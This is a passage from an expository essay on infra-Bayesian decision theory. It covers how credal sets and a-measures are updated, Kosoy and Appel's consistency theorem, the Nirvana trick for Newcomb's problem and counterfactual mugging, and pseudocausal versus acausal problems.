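With the yellow prize, the rescaled agent values every bet on the two remaining colours as if it were certain that the urn held 50 red balls, which is also what it would believe under maximum likelihood updating. Without the prize, it bets as if the urn held 30 red balls, the number that made the report least probable.

Both of these are known ways of updating a credal set. *When Do Credal Sets Stabilize?* (2025) lists three classical rules: Dempster's rule, the geometric rule and the generalized Bayes rule, which conditions every distribution. In the urn example, Dempster's rule gives the belief that there are 50 red balls, and the geometric rule gives the belief that there are 30. The infra-Bayesian update agrees with Dempster's rule when yellow pays the most it can and with the geometric rule when yellow pays the least.

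Economists have mostly looked for one rule for both versions. *A Rule for Updating Ambiguous Beliefs* gives axioms for conditioning every prior and compares them with Gilboa and Schmeidler's axioms for Dempster's rule. In *Ambiguity and Partial Bayesian Updating*, Kovach (2021) objects that an agent who conditions every prior infers nothing about its priors, while maximum likelihood updating selects among them too drastically. Kovach's agent conditions only the priors that made the observation likely enough, with a threshold that depends on the event. But the event is the same in both versions of the urn, so any rule that uses only the credal set and the event, including Kovach's with any threshold, produces the same beliefs in both. An agent that follows such a rule can't prefer red in one version and black in the other.

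The infra-Bayesian update also takes the payment for yellow as an input. Kosoy acknowledges that *Updating Ambiguous Beliefs* (Gilboa and Schmeidler, 1993) already contained an equivalent rule, which applies to an agent's ranking of actions instead of to a-measures. She sees the theory's main novelty as combining sets of probabilities with reinforcement learning.

### Why the result is no longer a credal set

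In the two versions above, the update happens to leave a single probability distribution, because yellow pays either the most or the least possible. Suppose instead that yellow pays 1/2. The raw constant is then half of 2/3 − a, a certain loss scores 1/8, a certain win scores 19/24 and the gap is 2/3. After rescaling, the two extreme compositions of the urn become:

| | Weight on black | Weight on red | Constant |
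|---|---|---|---|
| 30 red balls | 1/2 | 3/8 | 1/8 |
| 50 red balls | 1/2 | 5/8 | 0 |

The weights in the first row add up to 7/8 and those in the second to 9/8, so neither row is a probability distribution. Rewriting them as distributions wouldn't help, because an option that pays 1/2 on either colour is worth 9/16 by both rows, and any credal set must value a certain 1/2 at 1/2. In general, then, updating a plain credal set this way doesn't give another credal set. Updating an infradistribution always gives another infradistribution, provided that the remaining payoffs can still affect the worst-case value.

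Brittany Gelb's *Fundamentals of Infra-Bayesianism*, a more recent introduction, mostly covers credal sets, which it calls the "crisp" case, and then introduces contributions and supracontributions to go beyond them. The larger class can still be manageable. Aryal and colleagues point out that the raw update maps straight lines to straight lines and so creates no new corners, which lets a program store only the corners of the set. For the urn, these are the compositions with 30 and 50 red balls.

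Moving beyond credal sets also avoids a problem that Hanany and Klibanoff proved unavoidable with them. In their example of a divided stake, yellow pays 1 and the best plan is an even split that pays 2 on black and 1 on red, but no updated credal set makes the agent strictly prefer this split after "not yellow". The infra-Bayesian update keeps the even split strictly best, with a raw score of about 1.33, compared with 1.29 for the division that pays 1.5 on either colour and 1.25 for putting everything on the bet that pays 3 on black.

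### The consistency theorem

Kosoy and Appel prove that the update preserves the prior ranking in general. Let h be the history so far, meaning the agent's past actions and observations, and let ρ be its policy for every situation that does not follow h. Let σ and τ be two ways of continuing after h, and write ρσ for the whole policy that follows σ after h and ρ everywhere else. If V is the worst-case value of a policy by the prior beliefs, and V(· | h, ρ) is the value of a continuation after the update, then

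V(σ | h, ρ) > V(τ | h, ρ) implies V(ρσ) > V(ρτ)

and the same holds with "=" or "<" in both places. In words, if the agent thinks after the update that one continuation is better than another, it would have agreed beforehand, provided that its behaviour elsewhere is the same in both cases. The theorem also covers belief functions, which let the set of a-measures depend on the policy and so can represent a predictor.

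The proof depends on an identity that connects the two values:

V(ρσ) = V₀(ρ) + k · V(σ | h, ρ)

V₀(ρ) is the worst-case value if everything after h were worth 0, and k is the gap used in rescaling. Neither depends on σ, and k is positive, so ordering continuations by either side gives the same ranking. With the yellow prize, red was worth 1/4 + 3/4 × 5/9 = 2/3 beforehand, and black was worth 1/4 + 3/4 × 4/9 = 7/12.

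The theorem compares only policies that differ after h, so it doesn't guarantee that the agent starts with a good policy. In Grünwald and Halpern's guessing problem, let a correct guess be worth 1. If the agent would guess 1 after X = 1, then after X = 0 it gives guessing 1 a raw score of 2/3 and tossing a coin a raw score of 1/3, so it follows the best policy, which is always to guess 1. But if it would toss a coin after X = 1, then after X = 0 it gives tossing a coin 1/2 and guessing 1 only 1/3, so it tosses a coin in both cases, although always guessing 1 would guarantee 2/3. Kosoy and Appel's policies are deterministic, so the coin has to be a device outside the agent. The agent must first choose the whole policy, as in Dai's UDT1.1, and the update then gives it no reason to deviate from that policy.

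### What the agent has to carry

To compute the constant, the agent must know what it would have done in the situations that didn't arise. The urn example didn't show this, because the agent had nothing to decide if the ball was yellow. Kosoy and Appel give another example in which it matters. An agent sees a fair coin land and then says "heads" or "tails". It is in one of two environments and has no probabilities for them. The first pays 1 if the agent names the side that landed up and 0 otherwise. The second pays 0.5 after tails whatever the agent says, but after heads it pays 1 for "tails" and 0 for "heads".

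Suppose the coin lands heads. If the agent simply conditions, each answer is worth 0 at worst and 1 at best, so it has no reason to prefer either. The a-measures do give it a reason:

| What it would have said after tails | Constants in the two environments | Worst case for "heads" now | Worst case for "tails" now |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Tails" | 0.5 and 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| "Heads" | 0 and 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 |

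An agent should now give the same answer it would have given after tails, whether that is "tails" or "heads". The evidence is the same in both rows, but the better answer changes because the agent's answer after tails would already protect it more in one environment than in the other.

The constant is also an amount of utility, so an infra-Bayesian agent needs to know its utility function before it updates, whereas a Bayesian can condition first and decide what it wants later. If the infra-Bayesian agent's goals change after it has replaced the excluded outcomes with their value, the constant will be wrong because it was calculated from the old goals.

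In return, a single number for each distribution stands in for all the parts of the decision tree that the agent can no longer reach. As long as the utility function stays the same, updating on one event and then on another gives the same result as updating once on both. Having these numbers partly addresses Al-Najjar and Weinstein's complaint about the effort of planning everything in advance, because the agent then need only consider the choices that remain. But calculating the numbers still requires a plan for the rest of the tree. Kosoy and Appel treat knowledge of that whole plan as a theoretical standard that real agents don't meet.

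### Is consistency explained or assumed?

Al-Najjar and Weinstein also complained that Hanany and Klibanoff's agent believes different things about the same ball after the same report. Before rescaling, the agent here has the same weights in both versions of the urn, 1/3 on black and a on red. Only the constant differs, and it represents a payment, not a belief about the ball. After rescaling, that difference makes red look 5/9 likely in one version and 3/7 likely in the other, which is why the rescaled scores seem open to the same complaint. The agent also needs no new beliefs for each menu. Without the yellow prize, the same a-measures give a bet on black a raw score of 1/3, Hanany and Klibanoff's hedge about 0.31 and their bolder bet about 0.317, the same values as before the report.

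The agent chooses as a resolute agent would, continuing to evaluate its plan as a whole. Hanany and Klibanoff objected that such an agent may no longer satisfy the maximin axioms after the report. This is still true of an infra-Bayesian agent, since it values a sure 1/2 at 9/16. Kosoy and Appel start from a wider class of preferences, and the agent's preferences stay in that class after updating, so it never has to give up the principles it started with. This answers the objection if the wider class is as compelling as the original axioms, but someone who found those axioms compelling might not think it is.

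An infra-Bayesian agent therefore updates its beliefs, but if it began with the best policy, it still does what that policy prescribed. In this theory, conditioning goes wrong because it discards how probable each distribution made the observation and how much utility the agent could expect under each one if the observation had not occurred. With a single distribution, neither omission affects the choice, so Bayesians could ignore them. But the theory doesn't show that an agent ought to care about outcomes it knows did not happen.

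Suppose the coin example is changed so that the second environment pays 0.1 for saying "heads" after heads. Before the coin lands, always saying "tails" still has the best worst case, 0.5 compared with 0.3 for naming the side that landed up. But once the coin has landed heads, saying "heads" guarantees 0.1 and saying "tails" guarantees nothing. This makes it harder to avoid the question of why the agent should listen to its earlier self. Kosoy replies that one could equally ask a Bayesian why present beliefs should follow from past ones by Bayes' rule. She is interested in what happens if the earlier self can enforce its opinions, and she accepts that the earlier self may sometimes have reason to trust the later self's reasoning more than its own.

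This seems a fair defence of studying the rule, but neither it nor the mathematics settles which rule to use. Kosoy and Appel's update works for any function g, but consistency follows only when g is the utility the agent would actually have received. They note that setting g to 0 gives the closest parallels with ordinary probability theory, and that it means not caring about anything outside the observed event. An agent that sets g to 0 bets on black after "not yellow" even when yellow would have paid 1, and so abandons its plan to bet on red.

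## Newcomb's problem and counterfactual mugging in a worst-case environment

Hanany and Klibanoff's urn holds the same balls however the agent plans to bet, but in Newcomb's problem the contents of box B depend on what the agent will do. An ordinary set of probability distributions can't express this dependence. Kosoy and Appel wanted their theory to cover such problems too, so they use the worst case itself to keep the predictor accurate. As a result, a maximin agent takes one box in Newcomb's problem and pays Omega in counterfactual mugging.

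### Maximin with an unknown prediction

Suppose the predictor never errs, and a maximin agent treats her prediction as unknown. The agent then considers two environments, one where she predicted it would take only box B and filled it, and one where she predicted it would take both boxes and left B empty.

| | She predicted "B alone" | She predicted "both" | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take B alone | $1,000,000 | $0 | $0 |
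| Take both | $1,001,000 | $1,000 | $1,000 |

Taking B alone guarantees nothing and taking both guarantees $1,000, so the agent takes both. Tossing a coin wouldn't help, because taking both is better by $1,000 in each column. This is also CDT's answer, and it rests on the same dominance argument.

If the predictor is infallible, an agent that takes both boxes never finds B full, and one that takes B alone never finds it empty, so two of the four cells can't occur. The agent can't correct the table by deleting a column, because either prediction might be right until it has chosen. It also can't work out the prediction by modelling the predictor, because the predictor is modelling the agent. In an interview on the podcast AXRP (2021), Kosoy said that an agent thinking about itself can't have a perfect model of itself, so such problems quickly lead to cases where the truth isn't among the agent's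 hypotheses. It therefore seems reasonable to leave the prediction open, but the agent still needs a way to exclude the two impossible cells.

### The Nirvana trick

Kosoy and Appel exclude these cells by making them too good to be the worst case. "Nirvana" is their name for a state of maximal reward, which for now we can take to be unlimited. The trick has four steps:

1. For each policy the agent might have, write down an environment with that policy fixed in it as the prediction.
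2. Leave it completely open which of these environments the agent is in.
3. Send the agent to Nirvana if it ever acts against the fixed prediction.
4. Choose the policy with the best worst case.

The table for Newcomb's problem becomes:

| | She predicted "B alone" | She predicted "both" | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take B alone | $1,000,000 | Nirvana | $1,000,000 |
| Take both | Nirvana | $1,000 | $1,000 |

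The lowest entry in each row is now the one where the prediction is correct. Taking B alone guarantees $1,000,000 and taking both boxes guarantees $1,000, so the agent takes B alone.

Kosoy and Appel represent the worst case as an adversary called Murphy, who resembles Grünwald and Halpern's bookie but sees the agent's policy before picking an environment. The agent doesn't cause the prediction, but its policy determines which environment is worst for it. The order of moves therefore matters a great deal, though it made no difference in Grünwald and Halpern's early game. An agent that knew the prediction could contradict it and reach Nirvana, where reward is unlimited. A Bayesian with any prior over the two predictions would expect unlimited reward from trying this, so no single prior explains why the maximin agent takes one box.

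The trick works only if the agent's policies are deterministic. An agent that chose between one box and two by tossing a private coin would contradict either prediction half the time, so even its worst-case expected reward would be unlimited. Kosoy and Appel therefore treat any coin as part of the environment, a device that the agent can choose to consult and that might be biased or missing. This also removes the assumption that the agent has a source of randomness that nothing else can read. One problem on their list is a version of Death in Damascus, in which Death waits in whichever city he predicts the agent will go to, and the agent can pay for a coin toss that he can't foresee. If the agent's policy is to buy the toss and follow it, Death can predict that policy perfectly and still miss the agent half the time.

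The predictor can also be fallible, because Nirvana depends on whether the agent acts against the policy fixed in the environment, not on what box B contains. If the predictor is right 99 per cent of the time, box B is filled with probability 0.99 in the environment where "B alone" is fixed and 0.01 in the one where "both" is fixed. The guaranteed expected payoffs are then $990,000 and $11,000, as they were for the UDT agent.

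Nirvana's reward does not have to be unlimited to solve Newcomb's problem. If Nirvana were worth only $2,000, taking B alone would guarantee $2,000 and taking both would still guarantee $1,000. The agent would still correctly take B alone, although the worst case for that choice would now be a wrong prediction. Kosoy and Appel also consider a Nirvana that gives the ordinary maximum reward from then on. They find this version mathematically cleaner, but it can fail when the agent is very unlikely to get a chance to contradict the prediction, or would get one only in the distant future.

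One of the theory's developers later recalled the promise of infinite reward for something that never happens as a "weird hack that happens to work", but said that it now follows directly when the mathematics is set out as elegantly as possible. *Formalizing Newcombian problems with fuzzy infra-Bayesianism* drops the reward and treats a wrong prediction as a logical contradiction. Its basic object is a contribution, which is like a probability distribution except that its probabilities may sum to less than one. When the agent acts against the prediction, the process stops and the probability of that path disappears. The agent minimizes its greatest expected loss, and missing probability adds no loss, so a contradiction can never make the worst case worse.

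In Newcomb's problem, let the loss be 0 for leaving with $1,000,000 and 1 for leaving with $1,000. Under a wrong prediction, the expected loss is 0 whichever choice the agent makes, because no probability remains in that case. Under a correct prediction, the expected loss is 0 if the agent takes B alone and 1 if it takes both boxes. The greatest expected loss is therefore 0 for taking B alone and 1 for taking both.

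Either version avoids part of Schwarz's objection that an FDT agent has to suppose a mathematical falsehood. An agent using the Nirvana trick compares ordinary environments, each with a fixed prediction, and can take any action in each of them, so it never has to suppose anything impossible. However, someone must still decide which predictions to write into the environments and what follows from each. In these problems, the description supplies that information.

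### Belief functions and the Maximin UDT theorem

A belief function represents a predictor without including false predictions. It assigns to each policy π a set Θ(π) of a-measures, which are the weighted distributions with constants that the agent used for the urn. (The term "belief function" has a different meaning in Dempster–Shafer theory.) In Newcomb's problem with an infallible predictor, Θ(B alone) contains one distribution, under which the agent certainly gets $1,000,000, and Θ(both) contains one under which it certainly gets $1,000. These are the rows of the second table with the Nirvana entries removed.

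Kosoy and Appel prove that for a broad class of problems, including Newcomb's problem and counterfactual mugging, one can translate a set of ordinary environments into a belief function and back. Deleting the Nirvana outcomes gives the belief function, and adding them back in the right places recovers the environments. Kosoy and Appel leave the choice between the two forms to philosophical taste.

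A suitable belief function Θ must assign each policy a set that, like an infradistribution, is non-empty, closed and convex. The sets for different policies must also be consistent, so that what Θ implies about the first few steps of a policy agrees with what it implies about the whole policy. Finally, the agent rescales all the sets together so that, over all policies, the lowest value of a sure 0 is 0 and the highest value of a sure 1 is 1. Rescaling each policy's set separately would break dynamic consistency.

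The link with UDT is their Theorem 6, which they call "Maximin UDT". Let S be a set of policy-dependent environments. Each environment e in S takes the agent's whole policy, the history so far and the latest action, and gives probabilities for the next observation. This covers reliable and unreliable predictors, and also ordinary environments, which simply ignore the policy. Write E(U; π, e) for the expected utility of following π in e. To build a belief function, begin by letting Θ(π) be the set of distributions over histories that π produces in the members of S, each with a weight of 1 and a constant of 0, then enlarge and rescale the sets until they meet the conditions. According to the theorem, this always succeeds if S meets a continuity condition, and for every utility function U

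argmax over π of [ inf { E(U; π, e) : e ∈ S } ] = argmax over π of E(U; Θ(π))

"inf" is the greatest lower bound, which is the minimum when one exists, and E(U; Θ(π)) is the lowest value that any a-measure in Θ(π) gives to U. The policies on the left have the highest worst-case expected utility over S, and those on the right are the ones an infra-Bayesian agent would choose. If S has only one member, there is nothing to minimize over, so the agent picks the policy with the highest expected utility in an environment that may respond to its policy, as UDT recommends.

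The continuity condition limits how much the distant future can affect the present. For every ε > 0 there must be a time n such that, if two policies agree up to time n, the current behaviour of every environment in S differs by at most ε between them. The same n must work for all of S. A finite set satisfies the condition if each of its members does.

In a repeated Newcomb's problem, the condition allows a predictor who fills the box if she expects the agent to take only that box for the next 100 rounds. Changing the policy in round 1,000,000 then has no effect until about round 999,900. The condition rules out a predictor who fills the box only if the agent will take only that box in every round, because a change, however late, would leave the box empty today.

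Without a condition like this, there might be no best policy. Imagine a predictor who pays the agent at the start according to when it will first press a button. She pays 1 − 1/n if that will be in round n, and nothing if the agent will never press it. Planning to press later always earns more, but never pressing earns nothing, so no policy is best. Kosoy and Appel use continuity to prove that their agents always have an optimal policy.

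The theorem holds because enlarging and rescaling the sets changes every policy's worst-case value by the same shift and the same positive factor, which preserves the ranking of policies. It matters because the resulting sets form a belief function of the required kind, so Kosoy and Appel's update and consistency theorem apply. An agent that has chosen its policy using the left-hand side can therefore update on what it sees and still agree with that choice.

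### Counterfactual mugging after tails

In the counterfactual mugging, suppose that Omega is infallible, the coin is fair, and the agent has just learned that the coin landed tails. With the Nirvana trick, the agent considers two environments, one for each prediction Omega might have made. Tails had probability one half in both, so the update leaves a weight of 0.5 on what happens now and moves the expected value of heads into the constant.

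| Omega predicted that the agent would | Constant carried over from heads | Score if it pays | Score if it refuses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay | 0.5 × 10,000 = 5,000 | 0.5 × (−100) + 5,000 = 4,950 | Nirvana |
| Refuse | 0 | Nirvana | 0 |

Paying scores 4,950 at worst and refusing scores 0, so the agent pays. These are the values that the two policies had before the toss. (Kosoy and Appel's utilities run from 0 to 1, but the same sums in dollars give the same ranking.)

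In the urn example, each distribution had a single constant, which applied whether the agent bet on black or on red. Here the constant that applies depends on what the agent does next, because the worst case always matches the prediction to the action. An agent that ignored the constants would score −50 for paying and 0 for refusing, so it would refuse, as CDT and EDT agents do.

In the mugging, the gap that Kosoy and Appel use for rescaling exceeds the probability of the observation, whereas in the urn it stayed within the range of probabilities that the credal set gave to the report. If losing $100 has utility 0 and winning $10,000 has utility 1, the gap after tails is about 0.995, although tails had a probability of only one half. The gap is this large because it measures how much the agent can still affect, and through Omega's prediction the agent's response to tails also determines what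 happens on heads.

The version without Nirvana gives the same answer by a narrower margin. *Formalizing Newcombian problems with fuzzy infra-Bayesianism* measures loss from 0 for winning $10,000 to 1 for losing $100, so ending up with nothing is a loss of about 0.99. If the agent pays and Omega predicted this, the expected loss is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.5. If Omega wrongly predicted a refusal, the tails half of the probability disappears and adds no loss, while the heads half adds 0.5 × 0.99, or about 0.495. The correct prediction is therefore the worse case, but only by the equivalent of $50. The worst-case expected loss is 0.5 for paying and about 0.99 for refusing, so the agent should pay.

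### A coin of unknown bias

So far, the agent has been uncertain only about what Omega predicted, and the Nirvana trick resolves that uncertainty as soon as the agent picks a policy. Picking a policy doesn't resolve ignorance about the coin, because no policy makes the coin fair. Kosoy and Appel don't discuss this case, but their theorem applies to it.

Suppose the agent knows only that the probability of heads, h, lies between a lower bound l and an upper bound. S then contains one environment for each possible h, each with an infallible Omega. Refusing has an expected value of 0 in all of them. Paying has an expected value of 10,000h − 100(1 − h), as with a single prior, and this is lowest when h = l. So the agent pays only if l is greater than 1/101, or about 0.0099.

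| Lowest admitted probability of heads | Guaranteed value of paying | Choice |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | $4,950 | Pay |
| 0.1 | $910 | Pay |
| 0.02 | $102 | Pay |
| 0.005 | −$49.50 | Refuse |
| 0 | −$100 | Refuse |

An agent with no information about the coin considers h = 0 possible, so it refuses to pay. It refuses before the toss as well as after, so updating does not cause the refusal. If the agent learns that the coin landed tails, each environment gets a weight of 1 − h and, under the policy of paying, a constant of 10,000h. The scores then equal the values in the formula above, so the choice stays the same.

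The same calculation applies to an agent that doesn't know how reliable Omega is. Suppose again that the coin is fair, and that q and r are the probabilities that Omega predicts payment from a payer and from a refuser. Paying is worth 5,000q − 50 and refusing is worth 5,000r. If the agent can put no bounds on either probability, the worst cases are −$50 and $0, so it refuses. The Nirvana trick therefore represents the agent's knowledge that Omega is accurate, by rewarding the agent for contradicting a prediction, but it can't replace that knowledge.

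It seems harsh to turn down a likely $10,000 because the coin might be weighted almost entirely towards tails. An agent that minimizes its maximum regret (minimax regret) would pay. Paying leads to a regret of at most $100, if the coin always lands tails, while refusing can lead to a regret of $10,000, if it always lands heads. Kosoy points out that maximin can reproduce minimax regret if hypotheses may depend on the utility function. One way to do this is to set the constant in each environment's a-measure to 10,000 minus the best value that any policy could obtain there. Refusing then scores 0 at worst, when the coin always lands heads, and paying scores 9,900 at worst, when it always lands tails. But the constant now represents the standard the agent compares policies against, not a belief about the coin.

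A less contrived answer is that infra-Bayesian agents don't have to assume the worst about everything. As Aryal and colleagues explain, the theory has two ways of combining hypotheses. A Knightian mixture takes the union of the sets and evaluates the agent's choice by the worst case in that union, whereas a classical mixture gives each hypothesis a prior weight and averages their worst cases. Suppose the agent uses a classical mixture, giving weight w to the hypothesis that the coin is fair and the rest to the hypothesis that its bias could be anything. Paying is then worth 4,950w − 100(1 − w), which is positive when w exceeds 2/101, so the agent pays even if it gives the second hypothesis a weight of 98 per cent.

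This happens because so little is at stake under the pessimistic hypothesis. Paying rather than refusing changes the outcome by $100 under that hypothesis, compared with $4,950 under the hypothesis of a fair coin. In the extreme case, a hypothesis under which disaster follows whatever the agent does has no influence on the choice. The theory's developers gave a similar answer to readers who worried that maximin would make an agent plan its life around being hit by a meteor. Their answer works less well when the agent could reduce the harm with a moderate sacrifice, because more is then at stake under the pessimistic hypothesis and the prior weights matter more.

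### The best provable guarantee

Kosoy has also compared the Nirvana trick with modal UDT, a version of UDT for agents that reason by proof. For each action a and each level of utility u, a modal UDT agent looks for a proof that if it takes a, it gets at least u. It then takes the action for which it has proved the highest u. The name comes from modal logic, which has a symbol that can stand for "it is provable that".

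Her comparison starts with a single choice and no predictor. The world is in some unknown state s, the agent takes an action a, and its reward r(a, s) lies between 0 and 1. The agent has a credal set β for the state (she allows other infradistributions too) and chooses the action with the highest worst-case expected reward. Kosoy then adds a perfect predictor. The state becomes a pair (p, s), where p is the action that the predictor expects, and the reward becomes

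r′(a, p, s) = r(a, s) if a = p, and 1 if a ≠ p

The agent's combined belief, β′, keeps its earlier belief about s and leaves p completely open. Since no reward is higher than 1, a wrong prediction is never worse for the agent than a right one. The worst-case value of each action is therefore unchanged, so the agent makes the same choice.

The predictor has changed nothing, but the agent's decision rule can now be written as a statement about what its beliefs imply. This takes two more beliefs, each of which is a set of distributions over pairs (p, s):

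- Ωₐ is the belief that the predictor expects action a. It contains every distribution under which p is certainly a.
- Rᵤ is the belief that, if the predictor is right, the expected reward is at least u. It contains every distribution under which the average of r(p, s) is at least u.

The conjunction of two beliefs is the set of distributions they share, and one belief implies another if every distribution in the first is also in the second. The rule is to choose the action a for which the conjunction of β′ and Ωₐ implies Rᵤ with the highest u. In Newcomb's problem, with rewards in dollars, the belief that the predictor expects "B alone" implies a reward of at least $1,000,000, and the belief that she expects "both" implies no more than $1,000.

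This has the same form as modal UDT's rule, with implication between beliefs in place of proof. Using the worst case can therefore be read as caution about what the agent can establish, rather than pessimism about the world. A modal UDT agent ignores benefits it can't prove. Similarly, an agent that knows only that the true distribution is in a set can establish only that an action's value is at least the lowest over that set.

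Kosoy and Appel say their approach immediately solves the five-and-ten problem, a well-known difficulty for agents that reason by proof. An agent may take a $5 note or a $10 note. If it can prove that it will take the five, then the statement "if I take the ten, I get nothing" is true, because its condition is false. The agent might take the five for that reason. Kosoy's construction suggests that an infra-Bayesian agent avoids this problem because its belief β′ leaves every prediction open. Combining β′ with Ωₐ therefore never produces a contradiction from which an arbitrary guarantee would follow.

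Kosoy calls this a formal analogy, but it has limits. She had checked only for credal sets that conjunction and implication behave as described, though she expected the same to hold for infradistributions in general. Also, the implication between two beliefs is not itself a belief that the agent could reason about, unlike a conditional statement in a logical language.

### Is pessimism essential?

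A reader who summarized the theory for other researchers doubted that worst-case reasoning was doing any necessary work. Suppose the agent assumes the best case instead of the worst, and a wrong prediction brings an infinite penalty instead of an infinite reward:

| | She predicted "B alone" | She predicted "both" | Best case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take B alone | $1,000,000 | −∞ | $1,000,000 |
| Take both | −∞ | $1,000 | $1,000 |

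The agent takes B alone again, and Kosoy agreed that the two versions give the same behaviour in this case. The infinite payoff must be a reward for a pessimist and a penalty for an optimist. A pessimist who faces infinite penalties expects −∞ from every policy and has no reason to prefer any of them, and an optimist who is offered infinite rewards is equally indifferent. An agent that averaged over the predictions couldn't use either kind of payoff, because any chance of an infinite payoff would outweigh everything else.

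So in Newcomb's problem, pessimism only serves to match the prediction to the policy, and optimism works just as well. The same holds for the mugging with a fair coin, and whenever S has a single member, because the worst and best cases are then the same. The two rules differ when the agent is ignorant of something that its policy doesn't settle. If it knows nothing about the coin, an optimist pays, because it expects $10,000 from paying and nothing from refusing, while a pessimist refuses. The minimum in infra-Bayesian theory therefore has two separate functions, which Theorem 6 combines in one formula. It matches the prediction to the policy, and it handles ignorance of things the policy doesn't settle, but it expresses caution only in the second function.

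Kosoy prefers the worst case mainly because it yields guarantees. If an agent can learn a class of hypotheses and cares enough about the distant future, then whenever one of those hypotheses is true of its environment, it will obtain at least about the payoff guaranteed under that hypothesis. An optimist has no comparable guarantee, because its $10,000 from the unknown coin is only an upper bound on the payoff. Kosoy also mentions an unpublished theorem that virtually any guarantee one might want from an agent can be put in infra-Bayesian form.

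The same reader objected that people's aversion to risk looks quite unlike worst-case reasoning. Kosoy answered that the two may be closer than they seem. An infradistribution is equivalent to a concave rule for valuing options, one that values a mixture of two options at least as highly as the same mixture of their values. So, apart from some technical conditions, any such cautious rule amounts to worst-case reasoning over a suitable set of a-measures. But this makes it easy to find a set that rationalizes whatever an agent already prefers, and the reader asked whether something in the world shouldn't determine the set instead. An agent that uses a credal set at least assumes something that could be false, namely that the true distribution is in the set. For sets with other weights and constants, Kosoy suggested thinking of properties that a distribution can have to different degrees, with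 a guarantee that depends on the degree. The reader's worry still seems justified for constants like those in the regret example.

### A correct hypothesis to begin with

Another doubt is whether the theory adds anything to EDT. One reader of an introduction to it suggested that the Nirvana trick merely disguises an EDT agent that gives no credence to worlds where the predictor errs. The introduction's author conceded that this is right in Newcomb's problem, where both agents compare $1,000,000 with $1,000 and ignore the two outcomes in which the predictor errs. But the author replied that the agents differ in the counterfactual mugging, where an EDT agent refuses to pay after tails.

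XOR blackmail also distinguishes an infra-Bayesian agent from an EDT agent. *Formalizing Newcombian problems with fuzzy infra-Bayesianism* analyses a version with a 1 per cent chance of termites. The worst-case expected loss is $10,990 for an agent that would pay on receiving the letter and $10,000 for one that would refuse, so the infra-Bayesian agent refuses, whereas an EDT agent would pay. But neither example distinguishes an infra-Bayesian agent from an EDT agent that never updates.

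The smoking lesion is the harder test, since UDT and updateless EDT disagree about it. Theorem 6 doesn't settle the disagreement because it lets an environment in S depend on the agent's policy in any way that satisfies the continuity condition, whether through a predictor or through mere correlation with a lesion. The agent abstains if the environment makes cancer more likely under a policy of smoking, and smokes if the environment gives the lesion the same probability under every policy. Whoever specifies S has to decide which of these environments is correct, which is what UDT and updateless EDT disagreed about in the first place.

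Before analyzing Newcomb's problem, counterfactual mugging, XOR blackmail and several other problems, Kosoy and Appel warn that the analysis is "cheating, in a sense", because it assumes that the agent already has the right hypothesis. They are more interested in whether an agent with a broad prior could learn the structure of such a problem by facing it repeatedly. The model based on contributions is designed for this question, with a new prediction in every round. An agent that has this model among its hypotheses must learn to take one box for its regret to become small. Aryal and colleagues have run a small agent of this kind on Newcomb's problem. Learning to pay Omega would be weak evidence for UDT, because even CDT seems to recommend paying when the mugging is repeated.

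## Open boxes and a perfect predictor: where the translation needs repair

The Nirvana trick assigns unlimited reward to contradicting a prediction, so it works only if the agent gets a chance to contradict one. Kosoy and Appel found that the agent may never get that chance when Newcomb's boxes are open and the predictor never errs. In their version, box A holds $1, and the predictor puts $100 in box B if she expects the agent to take only B on seeing it full. *Infra-Bayesianism Distillation* uses the same amounts in a version with closed boxes, where the trick works.

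With open boxes, the agent has four policies, and the prediction fixed in the environment can be any of them. In two of these predictions, the agent takes only B when B is full. Those two lead to the same results, so they share a column.

| Agent's policy | Predicted: B alone when full | Predicted: always both | Predicted: both when full, B alone when empty | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B alone when full, both when empty (UDT) | $100 | $1 | Nirvana | $1 |
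| Always B alone | $100 | Nirvana | $0 | $0 |
| Always both | Nirvana | $1 | Nirvana | $1 |
| Both when full, B alone when empty | Nirvana | Nirvana | $0 | $0 |

The $1 in the top row causes the problem. If the environment's prediction is that the agent always takes both boxes, B is empty. An agent following the UDT policy sees the empty box and takes both, as predicted. It would have refuted the prediction by leaving the dollar in box A if box B had been full, but it never sees a full box B. The policy's worst-case payoff is therefore $1, and the agent is indifferent between it and always taking both. Against the predictor in the story, the UDT policy earns $100, while always taking both earns $1.

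*Formalizing Newcombian problems with fuzzy infra-Bayesianism* reaches the same result with the usual $1,000 and $1,000,000, using missing probability in place of Nirvana. Losses run from 0 for getting the million to 1 for getting nothing. Both policies have a worst-case loss of 0.999, although an agent that followed the UDT policy would actually have a loss of 0. Playing repeatedly doesn't help, because the agent learns to expect an empty box whatever its policy.

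The Maximin UDT theorem still holds in this example, because it concerns belief functions, and a belief function can assign the UDT policy the outcome in which the box is full and the agent gets $100. But the translation of that belief function into a set of ordinary environments fails.

### Predictions that the agent can refute

Kosoy and Appel call a problem pseudocausal if what happens to the agent can't depend on what it would do in situations that have no chance of arising. More exactly, suppose a distribution over histories is possible under one policy, and a second policy would act the same way in every situation to which this distribution gives positive probability. Then the distribution must be possible under the second policy too. The open-box problem violates this condition. Under the policy of always taking both boxes, it is possible that B is empty and the agent takes both. A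 UDT agent that saw an empty B would also take both, but this outcome is impossible under its policy because the predictor would have filled B. Acausal hypotheses don't have to meet the condition.

In a pseudocausal problem, the agent always has some chance of exposing a wrong prediction. In Newcomb's problem with closed boxes, it does so as soon as it chooses. In the counterfactual mugging, the coin lands tails half the time whatever Omega predicted, and the agent can then show whether it pays. In XOR blackmail with a 1 per cent chance of termites, an agent that would refuse receives the letter 99 per cent of the time if the blackmailer wrongly expects payment. An agent that would pay receives it only 1 per cent of the time if she wrongly expects a refusal, but it still has a chance to prove her wrong. Parfit's hitchhiker with an infallible driver is acausal, because a driver who wrongly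 expects the agent not to pay leaves it in the desert, where it can't show that it would have paid.

Kosoy and Appel's rule of thumb is that a perfect predictor causes difficulty when the agent makes a good situation worse to make it possible, because a false prediction then keeps the agent out of the situation where it could prove the predictor wrong. There is no difficulty when the agent makes a bad situation worse to prevent it from arising.

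Changing the predictor's rule turns the open boxes into a problem of the harmless kind. Suppose she leaves B empty if and only if she expects the agent to take both boxes on seeing it empty. The best policy is now to take only B when it is empty, which gets the agent nothing, and both boxes when B is full, which gets it $101. If the predictor wrongly expects the agent to take both boxes when B is empty, the agent sees an empty B and proves her wrong by leaving the dollar behind. The worst case is then the correct prediction, and the agent gets $101.

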